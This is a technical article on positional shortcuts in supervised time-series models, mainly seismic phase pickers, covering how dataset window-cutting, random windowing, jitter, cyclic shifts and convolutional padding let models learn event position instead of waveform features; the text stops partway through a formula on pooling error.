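# Positional shortcuts in time-series models: how dataset curation places labelled events at predictable points in training windows

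## How labelled windows are made and what a positional shortcut is

Supervised time-series models learn from windows, which are fixed-length segments cut from longer recordings. Each window is one input to the model and has a label, such as "contains an earthquake" or the time the earthquake begins. Dataset curators usually find the event first and cut the window around it, so the event appears at about the same position in every window. A model can then score well by learning where events occur in the window while largely ignoring what they look like. Relying on position in this way is called a positional shortcut. It works on windows cut the same way, but fails when the model is run on a recording that hasn't been cut around events.

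Earthquake seismology is a good field for studying how positional shortcuts arise, because the archives, the labels and the code that cuts the windows are all public.

### From a day of recording to one training window

*California Earthquake Dataset for Machine Learning and Cloud Computing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes the full record of one earthquake, the magnitude 7.1 shock of 6 July 2019 near Ridgecrest, California, as station CCC recorded it 34 km away. The archive keeps the station's output as one file per channel per day, and at 100 samples a second each file holds 8.64 million samples. The compressional P waves, which arrive first, reached CCC at 03:19:59.422, about 12,000 seconds into the day, and the slower S waves arrived six seconds later. The P waves' position in the file has no physical meaning, because if the fault had slipped an hour later, the same waves would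 have appeared about 15,600 seconds into the day.

The next step is labelling, which *Curated Pacific Northwest AI-ready Seismic Dataset* (Ni, Hutko and colleagues, 2023) describes for one regional network. Software compares the signal's short-term average with its long-term average and saves an event when several neighbouring stations show a jump together. Analysts discard false alarms. The software then proposes arrival times, known as picks, and an analyst reviews and adjusts them on a screen, usually reading P off the vertical channel and S off the horizontal ones. The Ridgecrest picks at CCC are manual too. A pick is a clock time, so at this stage the arrival has no event offset, meaning the time from the start of the window to the labelled event.

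The positional shortcut arises when a curator cuts a trace for storage. The stored Ridgecrest trace is two minutes long and begins at 03:19:23.668. The P pick comes 35.754 seconds later, so the metadata put it at sample 3575 of 12,000. Zhu and colleagues also show a trace from an unrelated earthquake in January 2023, with the P pick at sample 3335. Two traces are too few to establish a distribution, but these P picks fall within 2.4 seconds of each other, measured from the start of each trace, even though the earthquakes were three and a half years apart.

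The Pacific Northwest dataset shows the reason clearly because its cutting rule is explicit. For an ordinary catalogue earthquake, Ni and colleagues start the trace 50 seconds before the origin time (the moment the earthquake begins at its source) and end it 100 seconds after. The P offset is therefore 50 seconds plus the wave's travel time. Ni's tutorial for the same data, *Access curated PNW Dataset with SeisBench APIs*, lists one earthquake from 2002 at four stations, with P at 67.33, 62.38, 61.13 and 54.42 seconds. These offsets differ only because of travel time, and they span about 13 seconds of a 150-second trace. The curators left the long quiet stretch at the start so that users could trim and shift the data later.

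Many users do, since most networks take inputs shorter than the stored trace and the training code has to cut a second time. *SeisBench* (2021), the paper behind a widely used open-source toolbox, treats window selection as one block in a chain with normalisation and label encoding. More than 25 datasets had the toolbox's format by August 2026, according to *SeisBench DAS* (2026), so the same few lines of code can cut all of them. The central step in the source code of SeisBench is a subtraction:

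o = a − s

Here a is the arrival's position in the stored trace, s is the position where the window starts, and o is the event offset. Because a is fixed for a given arrival, the choice of s determines o.

One option in the toolbox starts the window a fixed b samples before the label. Then s = a − b, so o = b in every window. *Deep generative model conditioned by phase picks for synthesizing labeled seismic waveforms* (2023) uses 60-second training windows of this kind, with P always at 30 seconds. Another option is to leave s at zero. Zhu's (2025) loading script in *CEED* keeps the first 8,192 samples of every California trace, so the Ridgecrest P wave stays at 35.75 seconds. *Seismic Phase Picking* (2024) takes traces already cut to 12,000 samples in an Italian dataset and keeps the first 6,000, on the grounds that most arrivals in them fall between samples 1,000 and 6,000.

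The remaining choice is to draw s at random, which is called random windowing. Ni's tutorial cuts a 100-second segment with P in the middle, then takes a random 60-second window from within it. P can then fall anywhere from 10 to 50 seconds into the window, but never in the first or last ten seconds. The offset distribution of a set of windows is how often each event offset occurs in the set. Random windowing widens this distribution but does not necessarily make it uniform across the whole window.

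### What should happen to the output when the window moves

Whether a model's output should depend on an event's position in the window depends on the task. *Which picker fits my data?* (Münchmeyer, Woollam et al., 2021), a benchmark of six neural networks on eight seismic datasets, includes a task in which the model classifies the only arrival in a 10-second window as P or S. Shifting the window by half a second doesn't change the type of arrival, so the output should stay the same, which is called being shift-invariant.

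In the benchmark's onset-picking task, by contrast, the model gets the same kind of 10-second window but has to give the event's arrival time. If the waveform sits half a second later in the window, the answer should also be half a second later, so the ideal output is shift-equivariant. Zhu and Beroza (2018), in *PhaseNet*, set the task up as predicting a probability for every time point. They turn each analyst's pick into a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, train the network to reproduce that curve, and take the peak of its output as the predicted arrival, so the output curve should shift with the waveform.

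Following *Don't Think It Twice* (2024), let T shift a signal x in time, here by δ seconds later within the window. A classifier f is invariant if f(Tx) = f(x). A locator f that returns an event offset is equivariant if f(Tx) = f(x) + δ. Either equation can hold only while the event and enough of the signal around it stay inside the window.

Predicting a future event, such as a pump failure, is more complicated. The window holds only data from before the failure, and its last sample represents the present. If the model outputs the time remaining, it should again be equivariant, so a window that ends an hour later should give an answer one hour shorter and leave the predicted clock time of the failure unchanged. If the model answers yes or no to "will it fail within 24 hours?", the correct answer changes as the failure comes inside the 24 hours, and the output should be invariant only between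 such changes. Distance from the end of the window is legitimate information in this task, so a shortcut based on it is harder to distinguish from predictive skill.

### Shortcuts, and which regularities deserve the name

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) set out the general idea of shortcut learning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder or merely different conditions. In their toy example, the shortcut is position. They trained a small, fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the shapes appeared in other places its accuracy fell to chance, because it had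 learned the locations. Classifying by shape or by the number of white pixels would also have worked on the training set, since the moons were smaller, so nothing in the training data favoured shape, the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues add in a footnote that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut by design, but that is true only to the extent that such a network cannot detect position in its input.

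*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) defines a shortcut solution as one that has a low loss on the training distribution but a much higher loss than the intended solution on the different distribution that supplies later data. Time-series models are as vulnerable to shortcuts as image models. In *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025) added a small spike at a fixed position to one class of a two-class training set, and accuracy on the untouched test set fell from 90% to 49%, roughly chance level. *Right on Time* (2024) reports that popular time-series models also pick up confounders that nobody had deliberately added to a real-world dataset.

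Event offsets become predictable as a by-product of curation. A curation artefact is a regularity in a dataset that comes from how people assembled it and would be absent from the process they recorded. A model has a positional shortcut when it relies on such a regularity in timing instead of the signal that defines the event. This can happen in classifiers as well as locators. *Deep learning for seismic phase detection and picking in the aftershock zone* (2019) describes 20-second windows that begin 5 seconds before every P or S pick, with noise windows cut a minute before P and a minute after S. Position cannot separate P from S in such a set, but it can help separate both from noise, because the signal jumps at 5 seconds in arrival windows and almost never does in noise windows. Training on these windows therefore doesn't require a network to recognise a jump at 12 seconds as an arrival.

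Some timing regularities, though, come from physics, not from how the dataset was made. P waves travel faster than S waves, so they arrive first at every station. Mousavi, Ellsworth and colleagues (2020) point out in *Earthquake transformer* that analysts use this order when they decide whether a signal is an earthquake. A model that learns this order has learned a property of earthquakes that will still hold when the model is deployed.

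The same paper contains a clear case of the opposite. Its one-minute training windows come from the global dataset STEAD, and P arrivals cluster in the first quarter of these windows. The clustering is a property of the dataset, since nothing in the Earth makes arrivals more likely in the first fifteen seconds of a minute. When Mousavi and colleagues run their model on continuous data, they slice the recording into one-minute pieces, and an arrival can fall anywhere in a piece.

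Sometimes a model is meant to use position, and its users apply it accordingly. The benchmark by Münchmeyer and colleagues includes a classifier with a 4-second input, trained to output a P probability of 1 when a P arrival is exactly in the middle of the window and lower values as the arrival moves away from the middle. The user slides the window along the recording in steps of 0.05 seconds, so some window always has the arrival near its centre, and the output peaks there. Each output depends on where the arrival falls in the window, but if the earthquake comes later in the recording, the peak comes later too. The 5-second rule above might also work with small steps, but with steps of several seconds it could miss arrivals altogether.

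A histogram of event offsets can't show whether a fixed event position is a problem, because that depends on how windows will be cut in use. A P wave arriving at exactly 30 seconds in every training window does no harm if a trigger will always centre the window before the model sees it, but it is a serious defect if the model has to scan raw recordings.

### Why the test set does not notice

Trained models are usually tested on data held back from training. Mousavi and colleagues divided their waveforms at random, with 85% for training, 5% for validation and 10% for testing. Because the split was random, events clustered at similar positions in the training and test windows. A rule that exploits the clustering therefore works as well on the test set as in training, and it raises the test score without reflecting real skill. They shifted events at random within the training windows to counter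 the clustering, but not within the test windows, so the test score could not show whether the shifting had worked. They had to use continuous recordings to find out.

More test data would not help, because the test score estimates the model's average error over windows cut in this particular way, and a larger sample only makes that estimate more precise. Splitting by date does not help either if the cutting rule stays the same, though it is better than splitting at random for many purposes because it keeps near-copies of one earthquake out of both the training and test sets at once. The California dataset keeps its most recent year for testing, and Zhu's script crops that year with the same line of code as the training years.

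Testing a model on another dataset changes the events' offsets within the window, but it also changes the region, the instruments and the analysts' habits, so a drop in accuracy has several possible causes. A shift test isolates the effect of position by keeping the same event and moving only the window.

### What a guess is worth

When event offsets fall in a narrow range, a predictor can have a low error without using the signal. For example, if windows are 60 seconds long and the offsets are spread evenly between 5 and 15 seconds, a predictor that always outputs 10 seconds has absolute errors spread evenly between 0 and 5 seconds, with a mean of 2.5. If the offsets are spread evenly over the whole window, the best constant prediction is 30 seconds and the mean absolute error is 15 seconds. In general, the median offset is the constant prediction that minimizes mean absolute error, and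 for an even spread of width w that error is w/4.

Such a predictor is a position-only baseline, and a model's error means little unless it is compared with one. An error of 2 seconds would be impressive on the evenly spread windows but barely better than ignoring the data on the narrow set, where the "always 10" rule has an error of 2.5 seconds. On the evenly spread windows, the same rule has an error of 21.7 seconds, which is worse than the best constant there. For windows with P fixed at 30 seconds, the baseline's error is zero.

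Good earthquake pickers are plainly doing more than this. Mousavi and colleagues report a mean absolute error of 0.01 seconds for P, and they count a pick as correct if it is within half a second of the analyst's. In the 5-to-15-second example, the constant guess would pass that test in one window out of ten. So a picker with such scores on windows whose offsets really vary must be reading the waveform. Position can still come in as a second source of information. A network that outputs probabilities and fits its training windows as well as possible will approach Bayes' rule,

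p(o | x) ∝ p(x | o) · p(o)

where x is the signal in the window and p(o) is the training set's offset distribution. When the arrival is sharp, the first factor on the right is so narrow that the second hardly counts. When it is faint, the second can decide the answer, so an average over mostly clear arrivals may hide the bias.

In the 5-to-15-second set, p(o) is zero outside that range, so the formula, taken literally, also implies that the ideal fit would never report an arrival at 40 seconds, however strong. But the formula describes only the best fit to the training windows, and those contain no arrival at 40 seconds. A real network's response to one depends a good deal on how the network is built.

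## What random windowing does to event positions, by calculation

How far random windowing can spread events across a window depends mainly on how much recording the curator stored before and after each event. This is why a training set can go through random windowing and still have most of its events near the start of the window.

### How far one event can move

Take a stored trace of length L with an event at time a, and cut a window of length W from it. The window has to fit inside the trace, so its start s lies between 0 and L − W. If the window also has to contain the event, s can't be later than a or earlier than a − W. The random windowing code in SeisBench gives every start that fits the same probability. The event offset is o = a − s, so among windows that contain the event, every possible offset is equally likely too. It is uniform on the interval

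[max(0, a − L + W), min(a, W)]

The latest possible window start gives the interval's lower limit, and the earliest gives its upper limit. The event can fall anywhere in the window only if the interval runs from 0 to W, which requires W ≤ a ≤ L − W. The trace must then hold at least one full window length before the event and another after it, which we call full coverage. Without full coverage, the interval's width is the smallest of a, L − a and L − W.

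If L and W are both 60 seconds, the only window that fits starts at zero, so o = a and random windowing changes nothing. This happened when Münchmeyer and colleagues trained EQTransformer, which Mousavi and colleagues built for 60-second inputs, on the NEIC dataset, whose 60-second traces all have the pick at the same place. EQTransformer did exceptionally well on NEIC, but Münchmeyer and colleagues excluded the result because the network only had to output a constant.

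Now let the trace be 120 seconds long, the window 60 seconds, and the event 10 seconds into the trace. A window that contains the event has to start in the first 10 seconds of the trace, so the event's offset in the window is between 0 and 10 seconds. A larger offset would require more recording before the event, regardless of how much follows it. If the event is at 60 seconds instead, it can appear anywhere in the window. That is the only such position in a 120-second trace, since an event at 70 seconds, for example, can't appear in the first 10 seconds of the window.

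Most arrivals in the 120-second Italian traces that *Seismic Phase Picking* uses lie between these two positions. Keeping the first half of each trace leaves them there. Drawing the 60-second window at random would have moved nearly all of them towards the start. For example, an arrival at 35 seconds could have landed anywhere from 0 to 35 seconds.

Shorter windows are easier to cover fully, because a window can be no longer than the distance from the event to the nearer end of the trace. In the stored Ridgecrest trace, P arrives 35.75 seconds into the 120-second recording, so a 30-second window has full coverage but a 60-second window doesn't. The 60-second windows in Ni's tutorial come from a 100-second segment, which would have to be 120 seconds long for P to reach the windows' edges.

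### What happens across a whole training set

Offsets pooled across the many traces in a training set can stay very uneven. Myren, Parikh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Seismic Artificial Intelligence with Uncertainty*, trained the PhaseNet picker on random 30-second windows, redrawn on every pass through the data. Every earthquake window had to contain the P arrival. In their traces, which came from STEAD and the Italian dataset INSTANCE, P usually arrives in the first 15 seconds. They write that the random windowing "reduces some temporal bias, but some remains". By the formula, an arrival in the first 15 seconds of the trace can't reach the second half of a 30-second window.

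Suppose the traces are 60 seconds long and P is evenly spread between 5 and 15 seconds. If the training code keeps the first 30 seconds of each trace, the position-only baseline has a mean error of 2.5 seconds. If the code draws random 30-second windows that must contain P, each arrival is spread evenly between 0 and its original position. The pooled offsets are then concentrated near the start of the window, so the best constant answer drops to about 4.6 seconds, with a mean error of 2.7 seconds. Random windowing has therefore moved most of the arrivals but made their positions hardly any harder to guess, whereas full coverage would raise the error to 7.5 seconds.

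Myren and colleagues forced every earthquake window to contain the arrival. The code can also draw windows without using the label, but many of those windows miss the event. If the event is at 10 seconds in a 120-second trace, only one in six randomly drawn 60-second windows contains it. A 4-second window drawn from the same trace has about a 3.4% chance of containing any given arrival that isn't close to the ends.

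Münchmeyer and colleagues mixed the two methods. In two thirds of their draws the window had to contain at least one pick, and in the other third it could come from anywhere in the trace. They did this to keep noise from dominating the training labels, especially for networks with short inputs.

Forcing the event into the window changes how often each event appears, but not where in the window it can fall. The event at 10 seconds gets an offset between 0 and 10 seconds under either kind of draw. Suppose half the traces have their event at 10 seconds and half at 60, again with L = 120 and W = 60. Unforced windows always contain the event at 60 seconds, but contain the event at 10 seconds only a sixth of the time. Of all the events that appear in windows, 29% are then in the first ten seconds of the window, compared with 17% for an even spread. Under the two-thirds rule, the event at 10 seconds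 is in 72% of the windows from its trace, and the share of events in the first ten seconds rises from 29% to 52%. If every window has to contain its event, that share is 58%.

A rule that balances events against noise can also make event positions more clustered, because it draws more windows around the events whose positions in the window can vary least. Münchmeyer and colleagues applied the same rule to the development windows, which they used to choose between training runs, so the loss on those windows wouldn't have penalised a model for exploiting the clustering.

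### Small jitter

Another common method is to centre the window on the event and then shift it by a small random amount, called jitter. Ross, Meier and Hauksson (2018), in *P-wave arrival picking and first-motion polarity determination with deep learning*, trained a convolutional network on 4-second windows centred on the analyst's P pick and then shifted by up to half a second either way. They took five windows from each training seismogram, nearly 18.2 million in all. They shifted the windows to mimic not yet knowing the true arrival time.

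With this jitter, the arrival is always between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds into the window. A constant guess of 2 seconds therefore has a mean absolute error of 0.25 seconds and a maximum error of 0.5 seconds. The standard deviation of its errors is 0.29 seconds, compared with the 0.08 to 0.20 seconds that Ross and colleagues give for conventional detectors. A predictor that ignores the seismogram is therefore not much less precise than the worst of those detectors.

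Their network is much more accurate than the constant guess. Its errors have a standard deviation of 0.023 seconds after a few extreme outliers are removed, and 75% of its picks are within 0.028 seconds of the analyst's, compared with under 6% for the constant guess. The network clearly uses the waveform, at least when the onset is visible. When noise hides the onset, a network that defaults to the centre of the window is still wrong by at most half a second in this test, because the test windows have the same jitter. In use, its error on such a record would be as large as the error in centring the window.

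Ross and colleagues suggest centring the window on a predicted travel time or on the output of a conventional trigger. They chose a four-second window partly to tolerate errors in the predicted time. If the prediction is wrong by 1.5 seconds, the arrival is still inside the window, but at an offset that never occurred in training, so the jitter should be at least as wide as the centring errors that the model will meet. Ross and colleagues also point out that the picking network returns a time even if there is no signal in the window, so something else has to detect the earthquake first.

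Jitter may well be enough for shifts within its own range. In *Test-Time Augmentations and Quality Controls for Improving Regional Seismic Phase Picking*, Han, Tang and colleagues (2025) shifted the input by up to 1.5 seconds at prediction time and saw little effect, which they attributed to similar shifts in training.

Small jitter is also less of a problem if the windows weren't centred on events. *GNSS-FM* (Teutschmann, Crocetti and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to find the sudden steps that earthquakes leave in daily satellite measurements of ground position. Its 512-day windows seem to run along the whole record, with up to 20% overlap, regardless of where the earthquakes are, so the events should be well scattered before any shift. The windows with events are then shifted by up to 12 days. If all the events started at one position, this shift would spread them over at most about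 5% of the window.

### What can survive uniform offsets

Suppose that there is enough recording and every offset is equally common. Position in the window no longer helps a model locate the event, but a model can still locate the event from a landmark, which is any other feature of the recording that always comes at a fixed interval from the event. If the landmark is at time m in the trace and the event is at time a, a window that starts at s places them at m − s and a − s. The difference, a − m, doesn't depend on s, so no choice of window can remove it.

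A recorder's trigger might leave a click 5 seconds before every event. With full coverage and 60-second windows, 92% of the windows that contain the event also contain the click. A model can then locate the event by adding 5 seconds to the time of the click. A shift test wouldn't catch this, because shifting the window moves the click, the event and the prediction together. The model would fail only on recordings without the click.

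The ends of the stored trace can also act as landmarks. They don't appear inside the window when the trace covers all of it, but padding can bring them in. If a trace is too short, SeisBench can fill the rest of the window with zeros, divided at random between the two sides. Münchmeyer and colleagues describe one dataset, LenDB, in which the first arrival is always at a similar place in a 27-second trace. A 60-second window around such a trace needs 33 seconds of zeros, so the arrival's offset can vary by 33 seconds. A histogram would show offsets spread much more widely than before, but the arrival would still come about the same number of seconds after the leading zeros end.

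SeisBench can also move a window that would run off the trace to the nearest position that fits. This avoids zero padding but lines the window up with the start or end of the trace. If P is meant to be 15 seconds into the window but the trace has only 10 seconds before P, the window starts where the trace starts and P stays at its stored position of 10 seconds.

Position also becomes informative again if each window has to contain two events. Zhu and Beroza trained PhaseNet only on recordings with both a P and an S pick. If the window also has to contain both picks, d seconds apart, P can't fall in the last d seconds and S can't fall in the first d, however long the trace is. With the six-second gap of the Ridgecrest record, P would fall between 0 and 24 seconds in a 30-second window and S between 6 and 30. A rule that calls every arrival before 15 seconds P and every later one S would be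 right 62.5% of the time, and always right at a station where S comes 15 seconds after P.

P arrives before S because P waves travel faster, but P never falls in the last six seconds of the window because of the cutting rule. On a continuous recording, some windows will end between the two arrivals and others will start between them.

Detectors also need negatives, which are windows with no event, and these are often chosen by a different rule. Yu, Cai and Liu (2026), in *Convergent representations of elastic-wave structure emerge across deliberately distinct seismic training routes*, test earthquake models on laboratory recordings of tiny fractures and take their negatives from before the trigger. A detector trained on such pairs would see quiet windows and windows with an onset, but never one that starts in the fading tail of an earthquake. It could do well by treating any strong shaking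 as a new event.

The benchmark by Münchmeyer and colleagues can't show whether a detector does this. Where a dataset has no separate noise traces, they take the negatives for their detection test from before the first arrival, and they leave out earthquake tails because it isn't clear whether to call them event or noise. Their training windows include some tails, because a third of the windows can come from anywhere in the trace. If an event is at 10 seconds in a 120-second trace, every 60-second window without the onset starts after it, because no window fits before it. The event's position in the trace can therefore determine what both the negatives and the positives look like.

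### Corrections to the data

The cleanest correction is to cut longer traces from the continuous archive, with at least one window length on each side of the event. This is easy for the Ridgecrest record because the archive has the whole day. Random windowing then covers every event position, with real signal throughout. This correction isn't possible if the instrument only saved data around a trigger, and longer traces also bring in unlabelled events.

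Even with enough recording, a uniform distribution up to the edges may not be the best target. If P arrives a tenth of a second before the window ends, the model has almost no signal from which to detect it. The developers of SeisBench advise ignoring picks near the edges when each window gets a single label. They explain that picks just inside the window are very hard to distinguish from picks just outside it, and that the model's predictions can then depend strongly on how common each label was in training.

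With a margin of this kind, events never appear at some offsets in training, so the user has to allow for those offsets when applying the model. The EQTransformer code in SeisBench has a setting that ignores the beginning and end of each prediction, and a comment in the code gives the example of training picks that all fall between seconds 5 and 55. If the user ignores five seconds at both ends of a 60-second window, successive windows have to start no more than 50 seconds apart to cover every moment.

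Yu and colleagues used a margin when they repaired a test set. Their original crops had the labelled arrival in the centre, so a constant answer was always right. They then cut 6,000-sample windows with the arrival anywhere from sample 1,000 to sample 5,000, which raises the mean error of the best constant guess from zero to 1,000 samples. If they cut these windows from their longer, 10,240-sample crops, the formula allows offsets from 880 to 5,120, so they used nearly all of the available range.

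If a longer recording isn't available, the usual substitute is a cyclic shift. The code shifts every sample in the window by a random amount r and moves the ones that fall off the end back to the start. If r is uniform over the length of the window, the event's new position is too, wherever it started. Münchmeyer and colleagues used cyclic shifts to train EQTransformer on the datasets where most picks didn't have at least 60 seconds of recording on both sides, which a 60-second window needs for full coverage.

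The drawback of cyclic shifting is that it creates a splice where the end of the old window meets its start. If the event was *a* seconds into the window before the shift, the splice is now either *a* seconds before the event or *W* − *a* seconds after it. In a dataset like NEIC, where *a* is the same in every trace, the event no longer has a fixed position, but a model can locate it exactly from the splice. The splice can be easy to detect because the shaking at the end of the old window may be much stronger than the quiet background at its start.

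Mousavi and colleagues applied the shift with a probability of 0.99, but only to the half of each batch that they augmented, so just over half of the windows had no splice and kept their events where the curator had put them. If all the P arrivals were originally in the first quarter of the window, 63% are still there after shifting. A network that can detect the splice could also learn to predict arrivals anywhere in spliced windows and in the first quarter of unspliced ones. Such a network would still favour the first quarter in use, because real recordings have no splices. This may be part of why shifting only partially mitigated the problem with NEIC, as Münchmeyer and colleagues report, although their benchmark doesn't test this explanation.

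Cyclic shifting can also put S before P. SeisBench's developers tell users to make the labels first and then rotate them with the data, so a label shifted past the end of the window reappears at the start. If P and S are six seconds apart in a 60-second window, S comes first in one shift out of ten, and the network trains on an order that never occurs in a real earthquake.

The curator can correct the negatives by cutting them the same way as the positives. This means taking an event-free stretch of recording, giving it a dummy event time from the same distribution as the real ones, and running it through the same code for windowing, padding, filtering and shifting. Trace edges, zeros and splices then become about equally common in both classes. The curator still has to add windows from the tails of earthquakes separately and decide how to label them.

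The matching has to include augmentation. Mousavi and colleagues describe adding short gaps of zeros to noise waveforms with a probability of 0.2, and they credit their augmentations with preventing false detections at gaps in continuous data. But if earthquake windows never have gaps in training, a gap becomes evidence that there is no earthquake. Teutschmann and colleagues likewise shift only the windows that contain events. This is probably harmless, because they move the window along a real record, which leaves no visible mark.

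If every offset occurs but some are rare, weighting the windows can even out the offsets. Each window gets the weight q(o)/p(o), where p(o) is how often its offset occurs in the training set and q(o) is how often it should occur. The weighted average loss is then the loss the model would have under the target distribution. In the Mousavi example, with an even spread as the target, windows with P in the first quarter get a weight of 0.40 and the others about 2.0. The unequal weights make the average noisier, as if the set had only 62% as many windows. All the windows with extra weight are spliced, so weighting also gives the splices more influence on training.

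Weighting by position can also change the mix of events that a model learns from. In the Pacific Northwest traces, for example, a late P arrival means a distant earthquake, so extra weight on late offsets also gives distant earthquakes more influence. Cutting new windows at random can separate position from distance if the traces are long enough.

Weighting can't correct for offsets that never occur. If the event is 10 seconds into a 120-second trace, no 60-second window has the event after second 10, so there are no windows to weight up for the remaining five sixths of the positions. Adding a few traces with later events would make the weights finite but very large. If 1% of the windows had to represent that five sixths, each would count about 83 times, and the model would learn what late arrivals look like from very few earthquakes.

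## How a network can tell where it is in the window

A model can exploit an event's position only if some part of the model responds to position. Most time-series networks consist largely of convolutions, which in principle respond to a pattern the same way wherever it occurs. In practice, the edges of the window and the layers around the convolutions give the network information about position.

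### Why a convolution ignores position

A convolutional layer slides a short row of weights, called a filter, along the signal. At each sample n it multiplies the weights w by the nearby samples of the signal x and adds up the products:

y[n] = Σ w[m] · x[n − m]

The layer uses the same weights at every n, so if a P wave arrives 50 samples later in the window, the output is the same curve moved 50 samples later. This property is called shift equivariance. Steps that treat each sample separately, such as replacing negative values with zero, preserve it, and so does stacking such layers. A classifier that then takes the maximum or average over the whole window is shift-invariant.

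This argument assumes a signal without edges. At the first sample of a real window, a three-point filter also needs the sample before it, which the window doesn't contain. Most networks fill the gap with zeros so that the output is as long as the input, which is called zero padding.

*Don't Think It Twice* includes a test of how far the effect of zero padding extends. The test sets every filter to a moving average and feeds in a constant signal of 1, so any output below 1 is due to the padding. With a three-point filter, the first output is 2/3. The next layer includes that value in its second average, which also falls below 1, so the effect moves one sample inwards per layer. Six such layers affect 12 of 960 samples, or 1.25%, which matches the result for a network that detects seizures from wrist movements. In a heart-rate network with wider filters, pooling and 256 input samples, the padding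 affected every output of the last two layers.

A network can distinguish zero padding from a quiet recording, even when the recording is also close to zero because each channel's mean has been subtracted, as Zhu and Beroza do for PhaseNet. A filter usually adds a constant, called a bias, so after the first layer a quiet stretch has a constant value other than zero and differs from the new zeros padded around it. *An Investigation on The Position Encoding in Vision-Based Dynamics Prediction* (2024) found that when the input was constant and the filters had biases, only zero padding gave its network usable position information. When the input was all zeros and the filters had no biases, zero padding did not provide that information.

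### The padding studies

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze the weights of two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet-152, and trained one small convolutional layer to turn the classifiers' internal values into a map of horizontal position, which was the same for every picture. On new photographs, the rank correlation between the predicted and true maps was 0.742 for VGG16 and 0.933 for ResNet-152, compared with 0.012 when the small layer worked directly on the photographs. For ResNet-152, the correlation rose to 0.987 on plain black images, so the information can't have come from what the pictures showed. In VGG16, the correlation increased with depth, from 0.101 for the first block to 0.657 for the fifth. When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from VGG16, the correlation using all blocks fell from 0.742 to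 0.381.

A network can contain position information without using it. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) tested whether a network uses position by planting a cue in the training data. The task was to classify images by whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In training, the blocks were always near the top of the image when red was on the left, and near the bottom when red was on the right. One test set kept this layout and the other swapped it. The table compares four ways of treating the edges. "Full" padding adds enough zeros for every weight of the filter to pass over every sample.

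| Padding | Times a three-point filter covers the first sample | Accuracy, same layout | Accuracy, swapped layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% | 0.2% |
| Zeros, output as long as input | 2 | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular (wraps round to the other edge) | 3 | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full, with zeros | 3 | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Guessing would give 50% after the swap, so the scores in the first two rows show that those networks had learned position and almost nothing about colour. They also scored best on the test set with the same layout as the training data, which is the only test set most developers would have.

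The first row is consistent with Islam and colleagues' finding of less position information without padding, because the two studies measure different things. Without padding, every internal value comes from the same calculation on a patch of real input, so a single value reveals little about its position. But samples near an edge enter fewer patches. A filter that responds only to an event under its last weight can never respond to one at the first sample, so its maximum output over the whole window depends on where the event is. Islam and colleagues' result is more relevant to a picker with an output at every sample, and Kayhan and van Gemert's to a classifier with one answer per window.

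The receptive field, the span of input that can influence one output, determines how far from the edge this works. Kayhan and van Gemert put small pictures in opposite corners of a black square and added an increasingly wide black border. A network with a 33-pixel receptive field could no longer tell the corners apart when they were far from the edge. ResNet-18, which has a much larger receptive field, could still tell them apart at 128 pixels.

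In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) found that padding harmed a traffic-light detector. The detector gave a clearly visible light a score of 7% when the light lay in a certain horizontal band, but a high score when they moved the scene up or down. Padding effects had spread inwards and created the band. Retraining with mirrored pixels instead of zeros as padding raised average precision from 49.58% to 57% (counting a detection as correct if it overlapped the true box by at least half).

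They also found that the padding can be lopsided. If a three-point filter moves in steps of two over an even number of samples, it uses the padded zero at the start but never reaches the padded zero at the end. The padding is used evenly through d such layers only if the input length is one more than a multiple of 2^d. Enlarging ImageNet pictures from 224 to 225 pixels satisfied this rule for five classifiers and raised their accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 points. A seismic network with five such layers would need 5,985 or 6,017 samples instead of 6,000.

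### From images to time series

The arithmetic of padding is the same for time series as for images, and Kayhan and van Gemert derive it in one dimension, but the sizes of the effects differ. A one-minute seismogram has 6,000 samples, while a typical picture is 224 pixels across, so padding in a shallow network affects a much smaller share of the seismogram. Photographs also have a real top and bottom, which gives an image classifier a reason to retain position that a network trained on arbitrary windows of a recording lacks.

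*TS2Vec* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest example in time series. Its network learns without labels from two partly masked copies of a series. It has to give each moment similar internal values in both copies, but different values from other moments. The copies are normally random, overlapping crops, so a shared moment is usually at a different position in each. Without cropping, both copies start at the same point, and the network can match moments by numbering them. Yue and colleagues point out that internal values encoding only this number would minimise the part of the loss that rewards matching.

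To check whether the network was using position, researchers masked the entire input, so that the output could reflect only position, and compared it with the output for real data. Without cropping, the similarity approached 1 late in training on the ScreenType dataset, and the differences between series largely vanished. With cropping, those differences remained. The network could number the samples because the padding is within the receptive field of every output. Its ten blocks of widely spaced filters span more than 4,000 samples, while the training pieces have at most 3,000.

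The collapse is documented on one dataset, but across 128 datasets, removing the cropping lowered mean classification accuracy only from 0.829 to 0.808. The full training loss also compares different series at the same moment, where position doesn't help, and this may have prevented a complete collapse on other datasets.

### Other sources of position

Many networks flatten the output of their convolutions into one long list and pass it to a dense layer, which has a separate weight for every position and so can respond differently to the same waveform at 10 and at 40 seconds. If the layer outputs the event time as a single number, it doesn't even need to detect position. Training can set its constant term to the typical training offset and make it ignore the signal, which reduces the network to a position-only baseline. A network that outputs a probability for every sample can't do this with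 a constant, because the constant is the same for every sample.

Networks often downsample a signal by keeping the largest value in each pair of samples. In an example from *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), the signal 0, 1, 2, 3, … becomes 1, 3, 5, …, but moving the signal by one sample gives 2, 4, 6, …, which is not a shifted copy of the first result. Moving it by two samples does give a shifted copy. More generally, sampling at wider intervals turns fast oscillations into false slow ones (aliasing), and their form depends on where the samples fall.

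*Don't Think It Twice* derives a limit on the error from pooling L samples at a time:

error ≤ (L − 1) · 2πA · f_max / f_s

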